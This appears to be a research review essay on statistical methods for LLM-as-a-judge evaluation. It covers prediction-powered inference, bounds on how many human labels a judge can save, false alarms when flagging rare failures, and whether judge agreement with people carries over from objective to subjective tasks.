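
*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores the direct evidence they provide about the share of right answers.

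They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as those from the older correction. But with 40 to 50 labels in each comparison, the ordinary formula for human labels alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges seem to have added no precision here, probably because they predicted people's preferences poorly.

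Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the answers it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of right answers in the sample differs from the share in those answers, a difference the older correction can tolerate. The team should therefore draw a fresh random sample for each answering model. It should also avoid using earlier results to choose what to label next, because *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume independent selection. Some newer versions allow adaptive choices.

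The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with human raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated studies that ran significance tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model looks significant. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the raters' is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels.

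### Why a judge often can't halve the labelling

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such a correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many answers the judge grades.

The main version of the result assumes that:

- verdicts are yes or no, and the labelled answers are a random sample;
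- the correction is unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the model's score and the judge's error rates;
- it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions;
- the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

Even unlimited verdicts can remove only the uncertainty that the judge can predict. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, so the team still needs at least that share of the human labels it would need without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method does better and that PPI++ reaches this limit.

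The second step shows that at least half of the variance is left. Replace each verdict with x, the actual chance that an answer with that verdict is right. The variance left for such an answer is x(1 − x). Now imagine a judge that says "correct" at random with probability x. It is wrong with probability 2x(1 − x), so the variance left is half of its error rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if the original judge makes at least as many mistakes as the answering model, so does this random one. If the model's true score is s, the random judge's error rate is therefore at least 1 − s. The total variance is s(1 − s), so:

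> share of variance left ≥ ((1 − s)/2) / (s(1 − s)) = 1/(2s) ≥ 1/2

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, and the team still needs 56% of the labels it would need without a judge. A judge that accepts every answer also makes 100 mistakes, but it saves no labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving in human labels was usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

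A judge can exceed the limit if grading is much easier than answering, as it often is with a reference answer. Suppose the model being evaluated gets 80% of questions right. If the judge has to work out the answers itself and has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the team still needs at least 74% of the human labels it would need without a judge. If a sound reference answer raises both rates to 0.98, that minimum falls to 12%.

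This advantage shrinks as the answering model improves. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge that errs on 2% of answers makes twice as many mistakes as the model. By the same limit, the team then needs at least 68% of the human labels it would need without the judge.

### Rare failures

The same arithmetic can make most of a judge's flags wrong when it looks for rare failures, such as harmful replies from a chatbot. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and the judge is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies. It flags 99 of the harmful replies and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 99 of its 1,098 flags are right, or 9%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about as low as the failure rate, here 0.1%.

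Common measures of a judge's quality don't show when most of its flags are false. This judge agrees with the truth 99% of the time, less than the 99.9% for a judge that never flags anything. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on how common failures are. The first judge scores 0.99 on this measure and the second scores 0.50, but the 0.99 doesn't show that nine in ten of the first judge's flags are false.

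Correcting the total is also difficult. If the team measures the false-alarm rate on 1,000 harmless replies and gets 1%, the margin of error is about ±0.6 points, which is six times the true failure rate.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Its judges check replies after the fact for failures such as mishandled crises, false claims and flattery, and analysts review the flags. False alarms took up much of the analysts' time. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use, it failed to confirm 94% of them. One update to a judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the replies had not become less accurate. (Any error rates measured before such an update are out of date.)

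For 21 of its judges, the company chose the underlying model separately for each and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures counted. It also had most of these judges grade a reply up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run found a failure. Rohlfs and colleagues compared the judges before and after these changes on 2,482 synthetic cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
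| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The improvement is large, but the percentages don't represent live traffic. The team also tuned the judges on these same cases, and checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Rarity was only one cause of the false alarms. The two judges for shallow content and AI-style writing produced about 61% of the original flags. Each had flagged more than two-fifths of all cases, which suggests that their instructions were far too strict.

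Requiring several runs to agree can also hide real failures. If each run catches a failure 90% of the time and the runs are independent, all three runs catch it only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable for a review queue but not for moderation that must block harmful replies immediately.

Human raters can easily measure how many of the judge's flags are false, but it is much harder to measure how many failures the judge misses. If raters check 300 unflagged replies and find no failures, the true failure rate among unflagged replies could still be as high as 1%. In the example with 100,000 replies, a 1% rate would mean almost 1,000 missed failures, although there were only 100 failures in total.

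MagicSchool wrote 570 examples of severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and tested whether the judges caught them. After the changes, the judges caught all 570. For the judge with only 12 examples, a perfect result is still compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The test also covers only obvious failures of kinds the company had thought of.

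## Whether success on objective tasks carries over to subjective ones

A judge that grades trivia well can often also check specific points in a subjective task, such as whether an essay covers a topic. It is less reliable at combining those points into an overall rating. Its agreement with human raters drops partly because people also agree less with each other on overall ratings.

### The same judges on both kinds of task

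The cleanest comparison keeps the items, judges and raters the same and changes only the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* did this for questions about culture, with five judges and three raters. Agreement between a judge and a rater was 0.42 on how well the answer responded to the task, or 88% of the 0.47 between two raters. It was 0.21 and 0.24 on two more subjective criteria, or 58% and 66% of the agreement between two raters on those criteria.

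These percentages imply that agreement between two raters was about 0.36 on the subjective criteria. If the judges had still reached 88% of the human level, their agreement with raters would have been about 0.32. Roughly half of the fall therefore comes from people agreeing less with one another, and the other half from judges doing worse relative to people. With only three raters, this split is approximate.

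A legal study seems to show a much sharper contrast. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. The Court reasons about such cases in four steps, from whether the state interfered with free expression to whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) recorded whether each step was present in GPT-5.4's assessments and scored how comprehensive it was, from 1 to 5, compared with the Court's reasoning.

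The judges matched the raters on 96% to 98% of the labels for whether a step was present, but their scores for comprehensiveness correlated with the raters' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The raters hardly agreed with one another there (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09), while the judges agreed with one another much more (0.41). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

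The evidence on both sides of this contrast is weaker than it looks. The raters found the steps present about 98% of the time, so a judge that always answered "present" would have scored as well as the judges tested. On comprehensiveness, the raters were within a point of one another 87% of the time, but most scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation for a judge to track.

We can use the earlier formula for averaged ratings to estimate how well a fourth human rater would have done. If two raters correlate at 0.09, a fourth would correlate with the average of three at about 0.14, which is lower than any judge's correlation. The true correlation between raters may be higher, because alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If it were 0.20, a fourth rater would reach 0.29, and only GPT-5.5 would do better. The data therefore don't show that the judges were worse than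 another law student.

The judges ranked the three prompts in the same order as the raters, and the gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.52 points for the judges and 0.50 for the raters. But the raters gave their lowest scores to the step about necessity, while with two of the prompts the judges gave theirs to the step about whether the interference had a legitimate aim. A developer who relied on the judges could have chosen the best prompt and still tried to improve a part of the answers that the raters didn't consider the weakest.

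Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of task in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six model judges, ranging from GPT-4o to the much smaller Mistral 7B, scored 25 items from each of six datasets. Across all items, the intraclass correlation between the judges' average and the students' average was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on a 0–10 scale and 0.840 on a 0–100 scale.

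These overall figures combine datasets with very different results. The table gives results for the 0–5 scale. Li and colleagues published the reliability of each whole panel, which is higher for larger panels. To compare individuals, we can convert the reliability R of a panel of k members into the reliability of a single member with the formula R / (k − (k − 1)R).

| What people and judges scored | Two raters | Two judges | Judges' average with raters' average | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
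|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 10.2% |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 13.0% |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 9.5% |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 15.7% |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 10.0% |
| Quality of open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 8.5% |

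Model judges agreed with human raters much less on summaries and open-ended answers than on sentence similarity, yet the average distance between their scores was about the same or smaller. This can happen when most items get similar scores. An average error of half a point matters little if scores range from 0 to 5, but it hides most of the differences between items if scores range from 3.5 to 4.5.

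The judges also agreed closely with human raters on moral choices, which involve values, but poorly on truthfulness, which is mostly a matter of fact, so the distinction between objective and subjective tasks doesn't fully explain the results. Li and colleagues suggest that the truthfulness items were hard to score without a reference or more context. Agreement may depend more on clear cues in the text than on whether the question has a right answer.

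The scale matters less than the task. The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 was best for open-ended answers and 0–100 for sentence similarity. With only 25 items in each dataset, these differences may be due to chance. The inconsistency of individual judges across scales on the subjective sets is more informative. A judge's scores for the same open-ended answers on the three scales agreed at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.96 for moral choices.

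### Older results across many tasks

The broadest evidence comes from 2024 studies. Newer models have replaced the judges those studies tested, so the exact scores are out of date, but the results show which features of a task made judging harder.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items (unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench). GPT-4o's agreement with human raters averaged 0.28 (Cohen's kappa) on tasks with categories and 0.50 (rank correlation) on graded scales.

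Individual results varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on the ordinary part of Zeng and colleagues' instruction-following pairs and 0.82 on graded ratings of mathematical reasoning. But it scored 0.05 on one set of categorical labels for dialogue and −0.24, which is worse than chance, on a set of safety ratings. All the models did poorly at rating how engaging a text was.

Refusals explain some of the low scores on safety. When a model gave no valid answer, the researchers substituted a random one, which pulls agreement towards zero. Newer judges may be better at this kind of task, since four passed AltRA-Test on part of the same collection of safety ratings.

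The models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on text written by people than on text written by models. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but they call this speculative. The comparison mixes different datasets, so the tasks that used experts may have been harder.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by giving experts and lay people the same items. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their own field, and ten lay people per field compared the same pairs. GPT-4 was the model judge.

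| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with experts, plain prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with lay people, plain prompt | 80% | 80% |

The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests they are counts out of 25. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed its agreement by one question in each field. The gap between the judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other is only about two questions. The gap between lay people and experts is larger and appears in both fields.

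The explanations people gave for their choices show that some disagreements were partly about facts rather than taste. Dietitians rejected answers they considered misleading, for example about carbohydrates or the ketogenic diet, and a judge with more medical knowledge might do better on these. But the experts also valued brevity, and one psychologist noted that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The judge tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily change that preference.

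Research on software suggests that models do not always succeed on objective tasks. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, compared people with models on ten labelling tasks. The table gives average alpha for five of these tasks, using the three best models.

| What people and models labelled | Two people | Person and model | Two models |
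|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two functions have the same goal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Whether a code change resolves a warning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Whether a variable's name fits its value | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Whether a summary of code is accurate | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Whether a summary of code is concise | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

The models nearly matched people on variable names, but they failed on code changes, where the two human raters agreed closely. Whether a change resolves a warning is a much more objective question than whether a name fits well. Success on one objective task therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, let alone a subjective one.

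Two studies of newer models judging legal writing suggest that similar problems persist. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, the judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. Its agreement with them was highest on structured criteria and lowest on presentation. GPT-5.4-mini passed a replacement test on solutions written by people, with a winning rate of 0.60 where 0.50 is enough, but its winning rate on solutions written by models was zero. There were too few reviewers to establish this difference statistically, but it is in the same direction as the 2024 results.

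In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4o then marked the written part using eight criteria from the official exam documents. Its marks often differed from the examining committee's, though only three models took the exam.

### Why success may not carry over

An objective task has a right answer, so as a model judge's knowledge improves, its verdicts move towards that answer and towards the verdicts of competent raters. On a subjective task, two people can agree on every relevant fact and still reach different verdicts because they weigh those facts differently.

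Cao and colleagues had people and model judges compare pairs of answers overall and on specific qualities, mostly in cases the researchers classed as contested. The majority of people and the majority of judges agreed on 54 of 55 comparisons of specific qualities, and people were tied on the other one. But the two majorities agreed on which answer was better overall in only 13 of 22 cases.

In one of these cases, about setting a reminder, the raters agreed completely on the specific qualities, but their agreement on the better answer was 0.43, equivalent to a four-to-three split among seven people. They evidently saw the same differences between the answers but disagreed about which ones mattered. Most of the cases were contested, so 13 out of 22 probably understates how often judges and people prefer the same answer in ordinary use.

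A majority label hides this kind of division. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The label is "A", and a judge that picks A gets full credit. If people split 60–40 in favor of the same system on every item, a judge that matches every label gives that system a 100% win rate instead of 60%. Dropping the minority verdict does little harm on trivia, where a dissenting rater has usually made a mistake, but on a subjective task it removes part of what the study set out to measure.

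Model judges can also share tendencies that people don't have. In the legal study, the models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than the law students did. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, models agreed with one another at 0.74 on whether a summary was concise, but with people at 0.21. When several model judges give the same verdict, their agreement may reflect a shared tendency, which adding more judges of the same type won't remove.

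Model judges don't always share the same habits, though. The three judges in the legal study hardly agreed on conciseness (alpha was 0.08), because DeepSeek V4 Pro was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. In Li and colleagues' data on summaries and open-ended answers, model judges agreed with one another less than people did.

Measuring agreement between model judges is more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. If judges contradict one another, most of them must disagree with people on at least some items. Across Ahmed and colleagues' ten tasks, agreement between models had a rank correlation of 0.65 with agreement between people and models. They suggest replacing one human rater with a model when agreement between models exceeds 0.5, but the conciseness ratings would have met that threshold.

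Finally, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people's ratings may be non-attitudes, with no settled preference behind them. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same material more than once. In one dataset, 136 of 683 such pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

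Such instability limits how well any judge can do. If a person's scores from two sessions correlate at 0.5, and the variation between sessions is random, no judge can be expected to correlate with that person's scores above √0.5, or about 0.71. If a study asks each rater only once, readers can't know whether to compare a judge's correlation with a maximum of 0.71 or of 1.

The instability can also affect which label counts as right. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters had rated the material as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. A model judge might therefore appear too strict when compared with the inconsistent raters but accurate when compared with the consistent ones.

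That is not a good reason to discard every inconsistent rater. Some may have been careless, but others may have had real views that depended on the wording or on what they considered first. One person rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such ratings would improve models trained on the rest.

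### When a judge matches the group better than another person would

There is still a good case for using model judges on subjective tasks. If the goal of a study is to find out what most people think, a model judge may give the typical answer, whereas another human rater adds that person's quirks.

A simple calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose a share p of people, more than half, prefers answer A. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability p. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they can both prefer A or both prefer B. The judge's advantage is therefore:

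> p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

A judge that always picks the more popular of two answers agrees with a human rater at least as often, on average, as a second rater would. Its advantage is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when 75% of people prefer the same answer. When 98% do, the advantage is less than 2 points. A judge can therefore outdo a second rater only slightly on trivia, but by much more where people are moderately divided. If they are divided equally, there is no majority to match and the advantage disappears.

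Model judges sometimes agree with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with one another. On ratings of recipes, GPT-4o's correlation with the raters' combined scores was 0.78, while an individual rater's was 0.65. This comparison favors the human rater, because each rater's own scores were part of the combined scores. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, models agreed with people about the accuracy of code summaries more than people agreed with one another. AltRA-Test gave a similar result for restaurant reviews, where a model's rating raised the panel's agreement.

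Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a model could replace one rater per item on seven of their ten tasks, because the replacement did not significantly change agreement within the group. They warn against replacing more than one. Models agree with one another so often that a panel with several of them can appear more reliable while representing people less well.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* presents successes like these as the rule on subjective tasks. But Bavaresco and colleagues, whose study it cites, got much more mixed results. Of the roughly dozen datasets for which they could estimate a human upper bound, GPT-4o exceeded it only on the recipe ratings. Judges can outdo an additional rater on subjective tasks, but a team can't assume that its own judge will.

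A high score of this kind also doesn't show that the judge can identify why people disagree. A judge can gain the full advantage by always giving the most common answer, which helps predict a vote but doesn't reveal who would be unhappy with the result.

### What to aim for instead of accuracy

When a task has no right verdict, a team has to decide which feature of people's judgments the model judge should reproduce. The choice depends on the purpose of the study.

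| What the study needs to know | What the judge should match | What to collect from people |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer most people prefer | The majority verdict | Several ratings per item |
| How opinion is divided | The share of people giving each verdict | Many ratings per item |
| Whether an answer is acceptable | The verdicts that people consider reasonable | Every verdict that each rater would accept |
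| Which system is better, and by how much | The difference between the systems' average scores | Ratings of every system's answers |
| What a profession or group thinks | That group's verdicts | Ratings from members of the group |

The goal of predicting individual verdicts can conflict with the goal of describing how a group's opinions divide. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picks A on 60% of its runs and B on the rest reproduces the division of opinion exactly, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time.

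Measuring how opinion divides on an item takes many raters. With ten raters and a true split of 60 to 40, the margin of error for a single item is about ±30 percentage points. The average over many items is much more precise, but it doesn't show which items are contested. A judge's variation between runs may have little to do with the reasons people differ, so the team should check that the judge's verdicts vary on the same items as people's do.

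Even a good estimate of how people voted can mislead if some of them would have accepted either verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They contrast *forced choice*, in which a rater must choose a single option, with a *response set*, in which a rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Most rating tasks use forced choice.

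An invented example shows why the difference matters. Raters must say whether a comment is toxic. Some would accept only "yes", some only "no", and some either answer. When forced to choose, everyone in the last group says "no". Two judges each label the comment many times with a forced choice and many times with response sets.

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept either | Say "yes" when forced to choose | Accept "yes" at all |
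|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Judge A has the same response sets as the raters but says "yes" whenever either answer would do. Judge B has different response sets, yet its forced choices match the raters' perfectly, so a standard validation would select judge B. But if a website wants to hide comments that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, only judge A would make the right decision about this comment.

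Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to determine the response sets unless there is an option for every possible set. A yes/no question would need a third option, such as "either answer is reasonable", and an instruction to choose it whenever it applies. Alternatively, raters can mark all the answers they would accept. In simulations, one rating per item with complete options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with incomplete options.

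Their main example uses online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One of the options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody asked the raters who chose it whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers had to assume what share would have. If the share was 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that agreed most with the majority labels, made the same filtering decision as people on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so on 84%. If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better choice.

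The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Typical losses were smaller, but asking raters which answers they would accept costs little compared with recruiting them, and a team can start with a small sample to see how often people accept more than one.

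Splitting a broad rating into specific yes/no questions can make more of the work resemble an objective task. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI agents design software specifications, does this for open-ended responses. Two people checked 28 responses against lists of criteria, making 852 decisions each. The two agreed on 89.6% of the decisions, and a single verdict from a model judge agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time. Where the two people agreed, the majority of nine judge verdicts matched theirs 95.8% of the time.

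This approach uses what judges do best, but someone still has to choose and weight the criteria. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that people should do this, since people and judges agreed on specific qualities far more often than on which answer was better. The team should then check whether the combined score predicts the overall ratings of people who have not seen the criteria.

An easily checked result can be a poor substitute for the quality a study is meant to measure. In the legal study, it was easy to check whether GPT-5.4 had predicted the Court's decision, but the law students gave its reasoning almost the same average score for comprehensiveness when the prediction was right (4.27) as when it was wrong (4.20). A model that always predicted a violation would have been right in 77% of the cases without any legal reasoning.
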